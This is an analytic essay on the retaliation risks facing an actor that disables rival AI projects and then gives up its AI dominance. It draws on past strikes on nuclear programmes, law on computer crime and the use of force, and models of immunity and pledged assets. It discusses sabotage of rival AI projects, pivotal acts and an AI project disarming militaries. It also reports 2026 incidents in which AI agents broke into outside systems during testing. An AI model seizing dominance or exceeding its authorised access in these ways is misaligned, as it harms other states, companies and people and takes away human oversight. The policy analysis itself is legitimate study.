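Iraq responded mainly by building in secret. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on Iraqi sources, concludes that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, though it also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* reports that Saddam committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money at Tuwaitha, the complex where the reactor had stood. Ten years after the raid, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. It took the Gulf War, in which American-led forces bombed Tuwaitha again, and years of UN inspections to end the programme.

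It is hard to say how much of this the raid caused, because Iraq was at war with a larger neighbour and Saddam might have wanted a bomb anyway. The raid may also have achieved less than Israel believed, because Osirak was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons. If Iraq had tried, its foreign suppliers would probably have stopped sending fuel.

### Why Syria did not strike back

On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near the Euphrates in Syria. It was allegedly a reactor under construction that could have produced enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year, according to NTI's *Al-Kibar (Nuclear)*. Syria has always denied this.

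Makovsky (2012), who interviewed some two dozen Israeli and American officials for *The Silent Strike*, describes how Prime Minister Ehud Olmert and his advisers weighed a "very real threat of retaliation". After the raid, Brookings' *Iran the Lesson of September 6* called some form of retaliation "all but certain". No retaliation followed. Syria quietly protested the violation of its airspace and otherwise said little.

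The usual explanation is that Israel said nothing either. It did not officially admit the raid until March 2018, when officials said they had wanted to let Bashar al-Assad save face, according to JNS's *Israel officially confirms 2007 strike destroying Syrian nuclear reactor*. World Politics Review's *The Lessons of Israel's 2007 Strike on a Suspected Syrian Nuclear Reactor* also credits this silence with preventing a larger conflict. The Forward's *Israeli Silence on Syria Is Strategic*, written after a later air strike, points out that silence also helps neighbours such as Turkey and Jordan keep cooperating with Israel.

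But Assad had his own reasons to keep quiet. Complaining that Israel had destroyed a reactor would have meant admitting he had hidden one from inspectors, and his armed forces were much weaker than Israel's. Syria did not retaliate after Israel admitted the raid in 2018 either, but by then it was in a civil war and the raid was more than ten years old.

There is no confirmed evidence that Syria tried to rebuild after the raid. The raid may not be the only reason, since *Nukes Denied* in The National Interest argues that the civil war would probably have ended the programme anyway.

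### Stuxnet and the attacks on American banks

Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, while showing their operators normal readings. In late 2009 and early 2010 it probably broke about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. Security researchers discovered it in June 2010. Journalists have traced it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has admitted responsibility.

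Iran's response was also deniable. From December 2011 to mid-2013, hackers repeatedly overwhelmed the websites of American banks and other financial companies. American prosecutors later charged seven Iranians who worked for firms linked to the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force. The prosecutors counted 46 targets and put the cost at tens of millions of dollars. A 2013 National Security Agency briefing, which Edward Snowden leaked, described the attacks as retaliation for Western activities against Iran's nuclear programme. Stuxnet may not have been the only cause, because Western governments were tightening sanctions on Iran's banks and oil exports at the time.

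During the same period, assassins killed several Iranian nuclear scientists, and Iran blamed Israel. In February 2012 bombers tried to kill Israeli diplomats in India and Georgia. Israel blamed Iran, which denied involvement. If both accusations are right, Iran responded in kind to both the sabotage and the killings.

Stuxnet set Iran's nuclear programme back only briefly. Iran replaced the broken centrifuges within months, and by late 2013 it had about 19,000 installed.

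### Iran's two responses in June 2025

On 13 June 2025, Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign against Iran. The United States joined on 22 June by bombing three nuclear sites. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except a new one at Isfahan, whose condition is unknown, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Israel also killed senior generals and nuclear scientists. Iran reported more than 1,000 deaths.

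Iran retaliated against Israel on the first day and went on to fire more than 500 ballistic missiles, killing about 30 people. Its response to the United States was much milder. A day after the American strikes, it gave advance warning and then fired 14 missiles at an American air base in Qatar, killing nobody. Donald Trump publicly thanked Iran for the warning.

Iran's responses to Israel and the United States are the most useful comparison in the five cases, because the same government was responding to both attackers in the same fortnight. The American strikes apparently killed no one, while Israel had killed some of Iran's top commanders. But the United States was also much stronger than Israel, and Iran had good reason to keep it out of a longer war. The comparison therefore can't show whether the lack of deaths or fear of American power did more to limit Iran's response to the United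 States.

It also isn't clear how much of the programme survived. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, had planned to inspect the new plant at Isfahan on 13 June, but the bombing began that day. According to Reuters, the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. In March 2026 its head, Rafael Grossi, said the agency believed a significant amount of Iran's most highly enriched uranium was in tunnels at Isfahan. Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites, and on 19 November Western governments accused it of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief from the journal *International Security*, warns that such strikes can drive a programme underground and give the attacker a false sense of security.

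### The war that began in February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, on a much larger scale. Their strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. The American aims included changing the regime as well as stopping Iran from getting a bomb. The fighting has damaged more nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

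Iran fired back the same day at Israel and at American bases in the region. It also attacked Gulf states that hosted those bases, and it blocked the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil had been passing. Fuel prices rose worldwide, so countries that had no part in the attack on Iran bore much of the cost.

The attackers have also suffered heavily. Richardson (2026), in *Latest Pentagon casualty report for Middle East operations against Iran*, reported 21 American service members dead and 865 injured by October. The war had cost the United States an estimated $48.3 billion by 13 November, not counting damage to its bases, according to ABC News' *Iran war costs surpass $48B as lawmakers demand unreleased estimates* (2026). The war also contributed to the Republican Party's heavy losses in the midterm elections. Iran has suffered far more. Estimates of its dead range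 from about 3,400 to more than 7,600.

In June the two governments agreed to a memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium. In return, the United States would waive sanctions but not permanently end them, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). Iran faced a commitment problem because Washington could reimpose the sanctions after Iran had diluted the uranium. The ceasefire collapsed in July, when Iran attacked ships in the strait.

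By 3 December an American blockade had turned back 163 ships, and Iran said another tanker had hit a mine (CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*). The next day Iran repeated its demands for ending the war, and Trump said new Israeli strikes would "make sense" (CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*). Nobody outside Iran can yet say whether its nuclear programme will recover.

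### What made retaliation more likely

| Attack | Deaths among those attacked | Did the attacker admit it? | Retaliation | Delay | Programme afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, 1981 | 11 | At once | None clearly linked to the raid | | Grew in secret |
| Al-Kibar, 2007 | No confirmed figure | After ten years | None | | No confirmed revival |
| Stuxnet, 2009–10 | None known | Never | Cyberattacks on banks | 18 months after discovery | Recovered within months |
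| Iran, June 2025 | Over 1,000 | At once | Missiles at Israel and at one American base | Same day for Israel, one day for the United States | Unknown |
| Iran, 2026 | Thousands | At once | Missiles, drones, mines and a blocked strait | Same day | Unknown |

Iran retaliated all three times, while Iraq and Syria did not. Iran had missiles, hackers, allied militias and a coastline on the Strait of Hormuz. Iraq was busy with another war, and Syria was weak. The victim's ability to retaliate therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as the attacker's behaviour.

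The number of deaths also seems to affect how a state responds. The two attacks that killed the most people drew the fastest and most violent responses, and Iran's mild response to the American strikes of June 2025 fits this pattern. But the deadliest attacks were also the largest, and in 2026 they threatened the regime's survival, so deaths alone may not explain the difference.

The evidence on whether humiliation provokes retaliation and secrecy prevents it is mixed. Israel publicly humiliated Iraq in 1981 but suffered no military retaliation, because Iraq could do little to retaliate. Israel's silence after its 2007 strike on Syria probably helped prevent retaliation, but Syria wanted silence too. Secrecy did not protect the United States from retaliation after Stuxnet, although it may have kept the exchange small by letting both governments avoid a public confrontation.

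An attacker's visible strength did not reliably deter retaliation. Before the 2026 war, the United States assembled its largest force in the region since the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but Iran fought back harder than it had in 2025. One plausible reason is that Iran's rulers could stay in power in June 2025 by limiting their response, but had less to lose by fighting in 2026, once the attackers had killed the supreme leader and talked of replacing the regime.

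Five cases are too few to test any of these explanations properly. Retaliation followed three of the five attacks, or 60%, but even if the cases were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 15% to 95%. They are not independent, because Israel apparently took part in all five attacks and Iran was the target of three. The reluctant group in the earlier example would give up dominance only if it thought the risk of retaliation was below 19%, and these cases can't show whether the real risk would be below that.

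### Attackers that kept their power

The main limit of this evidence is that every attacker kept its power. Israel and the United States could always strike again, so the cases show only how victims treat an attacker that is still strong. Iraq and Syria may have held back partly because they feared a second raid. If Israel had then given up its air force, they would have lost that fear but still had a grievance. The record therefore probably understates the danger to an attacker that gives up its power, unless doing so also makes its victims less angry, which can't be tested with these cases.

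The cases also suggest that an attacker might refuse to step back because it expects the programme to return and wants to keep the means to stop it. Iraq's programme grew after 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran twice within nine months.

Some evidence on what happens after an attacker leaves office comes from a killing rather than an attack on a nuclear programme. In January 2020, Trump ordered the drone strike that killed Qasem Soleimani, a senior Iranian general. In November 2024, when Trump was president-elect, American prosecutors alleged that Iran's Revolutionary Guards had asked an agent to plan his assassination. Iran denied it. Mike Pompeo, secretary of state at the time of the strike, needed government bodyguards for years after leaving office because of threats from Iran. Trump withdrew them in January 2025, after returning to office.

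## Who would retaliate against an actor that disabled rival AI projects

The threats against Mike Pompeo followed a single drone strike. A stabilizing actor would have harmed several governments, many companies and perhaps millions of people, and after handing back power it could no longer threaten to strike them again. Few authors discuss what those it harmed would do then. Most writing on AI dominance is about how rivals would try to prevent it, so anyone estimating the danger after a handover has to infer it from that writing, from existing law and from what has happened to rulers and states.

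### Who would have a grievance

Foreign governments would have the strongest means of retaliation. The shutdown would have wrecked computing centres on their territory, perhaps with people inside, and shown that an outsider could decide what technology they may own. They could respond with missiles, covert sabotage, arrest warrants or asset freezes. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, so even a state actor could lose money it kept abroad.

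Targeted states might also blame a whole country for what one company did. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure rivals about its AI, cites research on Chinese reactions to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go. Chinese military researchers treated DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. If an American company disabled China's AI projects on its own initiative, Beijing might therefore hold Washington responsible. Washington would then have a reason to prosecute the company's leaders, to show that it had not ordered the attack.

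Rival companies would lose their chips and possibly their whole business, and many other people would lose money too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to AI, and that a record one-third of American wealth depended on those shares. If those shares lost half their value, the market would fall by a fifth even if no other share moved. Many of the people who lost money would be voters, and a government might prosecute the actor to win their support.

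| Injured party | What it lost | What it could do after a handover |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign governments | AI projects, control over their own territory, possibly lives | Military strikes, sabotage, arrest warrants, freezing of assets |
| Rival companies and their investors | Chips, models, share value | Lawsuits, seizure of assets through the courts, lobbying for a trial |
| The actor's own government | Authority, good relations with other states | Criminal charges, fines, takeover of the company, withdrawal of bodyguards |
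| People harmed in the shutdown | Relatives, health, work | Lawsuits, campaigns for prosecution, private violence |

If the actor is a government, the danger at home comes from whoever holds office next, as it does for a ruler who steps down. Private violence is the hardest to prevent, because people like the man who shot Talaat Pasha have signed no agreement and would have little to lose by breaking one.

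### Attacks before the shutdown

Rivals would have the most reason to attack before the actor became dominant. Most of the existing literature is about this stage, but an attack then would be prevention rather than retaliation, because the actor would not yet have harmed its rivals.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to sabotage any rival that tries to gain an AI monopoly. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear standoff in which neither superpower dared to strike first because the other could still destroy it. They argue that a rival's project threatens other states however it turns out, because a rival that loses control of its AI endangers everyone, and one that keeps control can dominate everyone else.

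The attacks would become more violent if milder ones failed. A state would begin by spying on the project and then secretly corrupt its training data or its *weights*, the numbers that store what an AI system has learned. Next it could openly launch cyberattacks on the datacentres' power supply or cooling. After that it could bomb the datacentres, or threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that building underground would prevent all this. Construction could take three to five times as long and would cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and the project could still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers.

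They hope that the threat alone will stop states from trying. But Patell and Guest point out that experts disagree sharply about how likely preventive war is, and they place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high extreme. War is less attractive to a rival government if it doubts that AI can deliver dominance, that the United States is close to achieving dominance, or that the United States would use it to destroy other countries.

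MAIM also has little bearing on q, the chance of punishment after leaving power, because a stabilizing actor can exist only if the threat of sabotage has failed to stop it. Sabotage could even create such an actor, because a state that disabled every rival project to prevent a monopoly would then have one itself.

Rivals may become frightened long before anyone can act. Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, argues that a laboratory does harm merely by intending to burn everyone else's GPUs. Other laboratories fear that it will destroy the world by mistake, so they become more desperate to carry out a pivotal act of their own first. The laboratory must also hire people willing to violate property laws and national borders. Its chief executive then has to wonder whether one of them will leave with the technology on a thumb drive and use it against the company.

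Fear of a rival plausibly speeds up a race. According to Axios, American laboratories and policymakers worry that slowing down alone would let China take the lead. That worry reflects ordinary competition and doesn't show that plans for a pivotal act make the race worse. Critch himself wrote in 2022 that no successful laboratory was then planning to carry one out alone, so there has been little to observe.

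Critch would prefer several states and companies to make the world safe in stages, each doing part of the work, though he does not predict that they will. If they did, fewer people would probably want revenge, because governments would have agreed to what happened on their own territory and no single actor would be to blame.

Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that rival AI projects could be stopped gently. In a passage that Critch quotes, he argues that an AI system able to stop every other group from building dangerous AI cannot be safe merely because it is weak. Critch accepts this but concludes that no single group should carry out such a dangerous act. They disagree mainly about whether many governments and companies could cooperate in time.

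Other participants in the discussion were also divided. One asked what would happen if Critch's pulse emitters were in the United States and the suspected rogue AI was in China or Russia, since the system might then in effect fire a missile at another country, possibly because of a false alarm. Another objected that extra steps would slow down the most careful developers, making them less likely to cause a disaster themselves without making a disaster less likely overall. A third thought a planned pivotal act had only about a 2–5% chance of being the solution.

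If Yudkowsky is right, at least some of the injuries in the table are unavoidable, and an actor that wants to give up power will have to do so among people who resent it.

### Retaliation while the actor is dominant

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would happen if the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human abilities in every area, pulled far ahead of everyone else. Such a project might be able to disarm other militaries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. It would be up to the project whether to return power by publishing its models or giving them to political leaders.

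On this account, retaliation during dominance would be nearly hopeless, and s, the actor's chance of keeping power, would be close to 1. But Forethought thinks a private company is less likely than a state to become dominant, because its own government can watch it and take it over by force. Patell and Guest also note that a state would have to reduce the expected harm from a retaliatory attack to a tolerable level, which is technically very demanding. An actor that could shut down AI projects but not stop nuclear missiles would still have reason to fear retaliation while in power.

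Weaker opponents could wait and prepare by rebuilding in secret, as Iraq did after 1981, collecting evidence for a trial, or recruiting people inside the actor's organisation. This might do little harm at the time, but it would increase the danger to the actor after a handover. Anger could fade over a long period of dominance. It could also grow, as in Basu's model, because each new project the actor shut down would give more people a grievance.

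If the actor handed back power by publishing its models, it would give powerful AI to every injured party just as it lost its own advantage. It might also bring back the danger that the shutdown was meant to end. Giving the models to one government would avoid that, but the actor's safety would then depend on that government.

### Prosecution under computer-crime law

The actor could face legal action even if nobody attacked it. Several cases from 2026 suggest how, although they concern accidents. OpenAI disclosed in July that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations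 of both companies, which could begin in December or slip to January. The Commission says it has only requested information so far and is assessing the replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, but the EU's AI Act exempts research, and legal experts question whether the Act covers incidents during tests.

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about its testing, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*. He wants $2,500 for each violation, the surrender of profits and a court order to stop the harm. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory faces. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state argues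 that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight.

A nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in September under the state's computer-crime law. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, quotes its argument that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents". The group relies partly on a Californian law, in force since January, that stops defendants from escaping liability by showing that their AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

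No court has yet decided whether either claim is valid. But neither plaintiff is Hugging Face, so a stabilizing actor that settled with every company it had injured might still face lawsuits from other people. It would also have a weaker defence than OpenAI, which did not intend the attack. An actor that deliberately disabled its rivals could hardly claim to have lost control of its agents.

Federal prosecutors could bring criminal charges. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law on hacking, intentionally damaging other people's computers can bring ten years in prison for a first offence, or life if the attacker knowingly or recklessly causes a death. The act also covers many computers abroad. Prosecutors usually have five years to bring charges, or eight if the attack damaged ten or more computers. There is no time limit if the attack created a foreseeable risk of death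 or serious injury, as a shutdown would if hospitals relied on the affected chips. An actor therefore could not count on staying in power until the deadline for charges had passed.

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act exempts lawfully authorised work by American police and intelligence agencies, so a company that acted on its government's orders would be legally safer at home, but not abroad. About 80 countries have joined the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which requires them to criminalise serious interference with computers. The actor's leaders would risk arrest whenever they travelled abroad, as Pinochet was arrested in London in 1998.

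The actor's obvious defence would be necessity, the claim that it broke the law to prevent something much worse. American courts generally accept this defence only when the harm was imminent and the defendant had no lawful alternative. The actor would have to prove that its rivals were about to cause a catastrophe, which would be harder the more completely the shutdown succeeded, because the catastrophe would never have happened.

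### International rules on the use of force

The UN Charter prohibits states from using force against one another, except with the Security Council's authorisation or in self-defence against an armed attack. Bombing a foreign datacentre would clearly be a use of force, and a computer attack that ruined its chips probably would be too. The Tallinn Manual, a guide to how international law applies to computer attacks, classes Stuxnet as a use of force but records disagreement about whether it was serious enough to count as an armed attack. On the usual view, only an armed attack entitles the victim to use force in return.

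The fear that a rival's AI might one day destroy humanity is a weak basis for a claim of self-defence. Lawyers who accept that a state may strike first usually require the attack it fears to be imminent. Israel claimed self-defence after bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor. The Security Council declared that Iraq was entitled to redress, but Israel never paid any.

The same rules would give the actor some protection after a handover. A state may use force to stop an attack but not to punish one that ended years ago. Injured governments that obeyed the law could only demand compensation or put individuals on trial.

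The International Criminal Court could in principle try a state's leaders for the crime of aggression, over which it has had jurisdiction since 2018. But it cannot try nationals of non-member countries for this crime without a referral from the Security Council, and neither the United States nor China is a member. The crime also applies only to people in a position to direct a state's political or military action, so a company's executives would probably face ordinary criminal charges instead.

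People who carry out orders may be in more danger than those who give them. In July 1985 French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbour and killed a photographer. France admitted ordering the attack, but a New Zealand court still imprisoned two of the agents for manslaughter. France then obstructed New Zealand's exports and got the agents moved to a French military base in the Pacific. It promised to keep them there for three years but brought both home early. The agents escaped most of their punishment because France was still powerful. A stabilizing actor that had given up its power could not protect its engineers this way, so they might oppose a handover even if their leaders wanted one.

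### How much risk a well-meaning actor would accept

Suppose an actor is certain to keep power if it stays (s = 1) but would prefer to retire. It values a safe retirement at R = 60, continued dominance at B = 40 and the loss from punishment at P = 100. The loss from violent overthrow no longer matters, because nobody can overthrow it. The actor hands over power if

60(1 − q) − 100q > 40

This simplifies to 160q < 20, so the actor leaves only if it believes the chance of punishment is below 12.5%. It wants to retire, but it would have to trade a certain 40 for a gamble in which it could lose 100.

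These values are illustrative, and the result is sensitive to them. When s = 1, the highest acceptable risk is (R − B)/(R + P).

| Change to the example | Hands over if the risk is below |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| Punishment means only fines and lawsuits (P = 20) | 25% |
| Punishment extends to the actor's families (P = 300) | 5.6% |
| Governing is more of a burden (B = 20) | 25% |
| Retirement is less attractive (R = 45) | 3.4% |

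The relevant q is the chance that anyone punishes the actor. If four groups each have an independent 3% chance of punishing it, the combined risk is about 11.5%, and the actor retires. Adding a fifth such group raises the risk to about 14%, and the actor stays. Protection from the most dangerous group might therefore not be enough. The risks are probably related, since a trial in one country can encourage others, as seems to have happened with Pinochet. If each of the five groups still had a 3% chance, that would make the combined risk somewhat lower than 14%.

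A well-meaning actor would presumably also care about everyone else. If it valued the handover's benefit to the world at 40, it would accept a risk of punishment of up to 37.5%. If it expected its successors to misuse their power and counted that as a loss of 20, it would be indifferent between retiring and keeping power even if retirement were perfectly safe. Its opinion of its successors could therefore matter more than its fear of punishment.

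Such an actor is sure of keeping power, so it can also postpone the decision to step down at little risk to itself. It may keep waiting for the danger to fall even if leaving is already safe enough.

### What could make retaliation milder or more severe

Iran's limited response to the American strikes of June 2025 suggests that retaliation might be mild if nobody died in the shutdown, though fear of American power may also have restrained Iran. Those harmed by the shutdown would lose any such fear of the actor once it handed back power. A shutdown without deaths would still carry lighter criminal penalties and leave fewer people with a personal reason for revenge.

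The injured might also forgive the actor if they gained from the result. Their main gain would be avoiding a catastrophe that they may not believe was coming. Money and useful technology would be easier to recognise as gains. Forethought recommends giving countries outside a leading AI project major benefits from it, along with credible assurances about their sovereignty, so that they have less reason to attack it beforehand. The same benefits could reduce anger afterwards. But the benefits might go to a country's government or its public as a whole, while its ruined investors and bereaved families received little.

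People who helped plan the handover would have another reason to respect it, because they would lose whatever they had negotiated for themselves if it broke down. The amnesty that followed Uruguay's negotiated transition lasted far longer than the one Argentina's generals gave themselves, though the two countries differed in other ways. An agreement among governments would not bind companies or private citizens.

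Another comparison is the end of colonial rule, when dominant powers gave up territory to people they had often treated brutally. Former colonies rarely attacked their former rulers. Some seized property instead, as when Indonesia took over Dutch companies in the late 1950s. This suggests that a dominant AI actor might lose its assets but keep its life and liberty. However, the former rulers usually remained much stronger than their former colonies, so the comparison isn't evidence of what happens when the injured side becomes the stronger one.

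Retaliation could be most severe in that situation. Patell and Guest give two reasons why other countries might not believe a powerful state's promise of restraint. The first is the *power shift* problem, in which a promise made under today's constraints may not hold once the state is far more powerful. The second is the *type shift* problem, in which the state's intentions change because its officials are replaced or because power changes them. Patell and Guest are writing about a state that is becoming dominant, but the same doubts would apply to any promise that injured governments made to a stabilizing actor before it handed power to them.

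Powerful AI would also make revenge easier for small groups, which could use it to find a retired leader or break into the computers that protect them. These dangers would last beyond the first few years. A risk of one in 200 each year adds up to about 14% over a 30-year retirement, which is more than the actor in the example would accept.

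## Designing guarantees for an actor that gives up AI dominance

The surest protection against decades of possible revenge is a defence that nobody can defeat, but an actor that keeps one has not given up its dominance. If it hands its AI systems to a group of governments but keeps enough computing power to block any attack on its people or property, it can also ignore court orders and perhaps shut down other AI projects again. The governments would then have received very little. If it keeps no such computing power, its safety depends on the restraint of people it has injured.

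Former rulers pose a milder form of this problem. Pinochet's command of the army protected him and let him intimidate the elected government, but it could never have given him control of other countries. A stabilizing actor's defences might give it that kind of control. We can only infer how treaties, claims settlements and plans for AI agreements would apply to such an actor.

### Protecting people but not the organisation

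The people who carried out the shutdown risk prison or assassination, while their organisation mainly risks losing its money or independence, or facing war if it is a state.

The difference affects how much risk the actor will accept. In the earlier example, a well-meaning actor that was certain of keeping power valued a safe retirement at 60, continued dominance at 40, severe punishment at −100, and fines and lawsuits at −20. If p is the chance of severe punishment and f is the chance of a purely financial penalty, it hands over power if

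60(1 − p − f) − 100p − 20f > 40

This simplifies to 160p + 80f < 20. One percentage point of prison risk counts as much as two points of financial risk. If p is 5%, the actor will accept a financial risk of up to 15%.

A guarantee can therefore protect the people thoroughly while barely protecting the company. This also makes a return to power less likely, because the company could repeat the shutdown if it kept its staff, chips and legal protection, but not if it were dissolved. The guarantee should cover engineers as well as executives.

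A state can't dissolve itself as a company can. Its citizens, most of whom had no say in the shutdown, will still live on its territory. The state needs protection from attack and from ruinous reparations, and its leaders need the same personal protection as a company's leaders.

### Four tests

Anyone judging a guarantee for a stabilizing actor can ask four questions:

1. Does it outlast the handover? A protection that relies on the power the actor is giving up will fail just when the actor needs it.
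2. Does it bind those who can do harm? They include foreign governments, courts, ruined companies and private individuals.
3. Can it be checked? The actor needs early warning of a broken promise, and everyone else needs to know that the actor has no hidden weapons or chips.
4. Can anyone use it to retake power? This applies to the actor and to whoever runs the guarantee.

The tests conflict because the actor will most trust a protection it controls itself, and that control will make everyone else distrust the protection.

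### Immunity under treaty and national law

Governments could sign a treaty promising not to prosecute or extradite anyone for the shutdown, and write that promise into their own laws. They would have more legal freedom to make this promise than to make a similar one to a culpable ruler, at least if the shutdown killed few people, because the treaties that require prosecution mostly concern genocide, torture and grave war crimes.

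Such promises have sometimes held under pressure. In the 1981 agreement that freed the American hostages in Tehran, the United States promised to bar them from suing Iran. American courts dismissed the hostages' lawsuits for decades, despite public sympathy for the hostages and almost none for Iran. In 2008 Congress shielded telephone companies from dozens of lawsuits over their help with warrantless wiretapping, and the courts upheld the law.

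A case from Iraq is less encouraging. On 27 June 2004, the day before it returned sovereignty to Iraqis, the American-led occupation authority renewed a decree that kept foreign contractors out of Iraqi courts. In 2007 guards from the American firm Blackwater killed 17 civilians in Baghdad. Contractors lost their immunity at the start of 2009, only four and a half years after the handover, while the United States still had more than 100,000 troops in the country.

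A stabilizing actor would need immunity in every country whose courts could reach it, but some governments might refuse to sign the treaty, and others might withdraw later. If withdrawal took ten years, the actor's people would at least have time to move somewhere safer. Everyone would see an arrest that broke the treaty, but a government could deny arranging a secret killing. Immunity passes the test on retaking power if it covers only past acts and ends for anyone who tries to seize dominance again. Promising immunity before any shutdown could encourage one.

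### Paying for the disabled projects

Compensation could reduce the anger that makes people want a trial, but it would be very expensive. According to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), companies and governments will spend almost $1 trillion on data centres in 2026. America's largest technology companies alone will spend some $670 billion. After Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, a UN commission awarded $52.4 billion to about 1.5 million claimants, and Iraq took until 2022 to pay it out of oil revenue. Replacing one year's data centres would cost about nineteen times as much, without covering lost profits or fallen share prices.

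Probably only an actor whose own AI had made it extraordinarily rich could pay that much. It could offer computing power instead of money, but this would help the recipients restart the projects the actor had shut down.

The timing of payments matters as well as their size. Suppose the actor owes a government 100 in ten equal yearly payments, and the government would gain 25 by putting the actor's leaders on trial. If a trial cancels the remaining payments, the government has reason to wait until after the eighth, when it would lose only 20. A permanent endowment of 100 that pays out 5 a year would avoid this decline, because a government that broke the deal would always lose the same future income. The actor should not control the endowment, because it could then threaten to stop payments and gain power over governments that depended on them.

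Gaddafi's Libya reached a settlement of this kind in 2008. It paid $1.5 billion to settle American claims over the bombing of an airliner and other attacks, and the United States restored Libya's immunity from those lawsuits. The settlement protected the Libyan state in American courts, but it did not protect Gaddafi when American aircraft began bombing his forces less than three years later.

### Guarantors and retained weapons

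An outside guarantor must be able to hurt whoever breaks the deal. The world's strongest governments are among those most likely to retaliate against a stabilizing actor, and a guarantor that could overpower all of them would itself be dominant.

Several powers could instead jointly guarantee the actor's safety and restrain one another. Ukraine relied on a weak version of this in 1994, when it agreed to give up the nuclear weapons the Soviet Union had left on its territory. Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders, but their memorandum included no penalty for a breach. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. A joint guarantee for a stabilizing actor would have to specify what the other guarantors must do if one of them attacks.

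The actor might prefer to rely on its own weapons. LawAI explains that a country with a nuclear arsenal can deter even a far stronger enemy if enough of the arsenal would survive a surprise attack to strike back. A state that already has nuclear weapons could therefore give up its AI dominance but keep its arsenal. Its rivals are used to living with that threat, and nuclear weapons alone don't allow a state to shut down AI projects everywhere.

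A company has no such arsenal, and governments are unlikely to let it build one. If it kept a powerful AI system for cyberattacks instead, nobody could easily check how much damage that system could do. The system would have to stay hidden to survive a first strike, but hiding it would prevent inspection. Nuclear powers partly solved this problem by letting inspectors count the missile tubes on a submarine without revealing where it went at sea. Software is harder to count because its owner can copy it.

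Even purely defensive systems can help their owner attack. An AI that finds weaknesses in its owner's network to repair them can also find weaknesses in other people's networks, and a perfect missile shield would let its owner attack without fearing retaliation. No deterrent helps much against ordinary prosecution, because a threat to start a war over the arrest of a retired engineer is hard to believe.

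### Pledged assets

Under a pledge, each party gives a custodian something valuable and loses it if they break the deal. In the amnesty game, the new government gained 5 and lost 2 by punishing the former ruler, a net gain of 3, so a pledge worth more than 3 would deter it. If the custodian enforced the loss only 60% of the time, the pledge would have to be worth more than 5.

The 1981 hostage agreement also included a pledge. Iran placed $1 billion in an account in the Netherlands to pay claims that Americans won before a joint tribunal, and promised to top it up whenever the balance fell below $500 million. Americans received more than $2 billion from the tribunal's awards, even though the two governments remained enemies. But Iran stopped maintaining the promised balance in the early 1990s, so a stabilizing actor should ask governments to deposit the whole pledge before the handover.

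The actor should not collect the pledge after a breach, because that would give it a reason to provoke one. The money could go to the governments that kept their word. Splitting the deposits among custodians in several countries would make it harder for one powerful government to take its deposit back. The arrangement would not cover private avengers, because they would refuse to pledge anything.

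### Mutually assured compute destruction

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses computer chips as the pledge in an agreement between the United States and China. The group calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the two governments agree to slow AI research while their companies keep building data centres. If the agreement collapsed, they could race towards superintelligence with far more computing power than before. *Mutually assured compute destruction* is meant to prevent this by letting each government destroy the other's new data centres.

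In the scenario, China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia. The two governments choose these hosts because they are the countries "least secure against their rival's military intervention", and compensate them with money, jobs and a share in the AI economy. If the deal ends, American and Canadian forces move to take over the Chinese data centres, and China destroys its chips rather than lose them. The same happens in Mongolia with the roles reversed.

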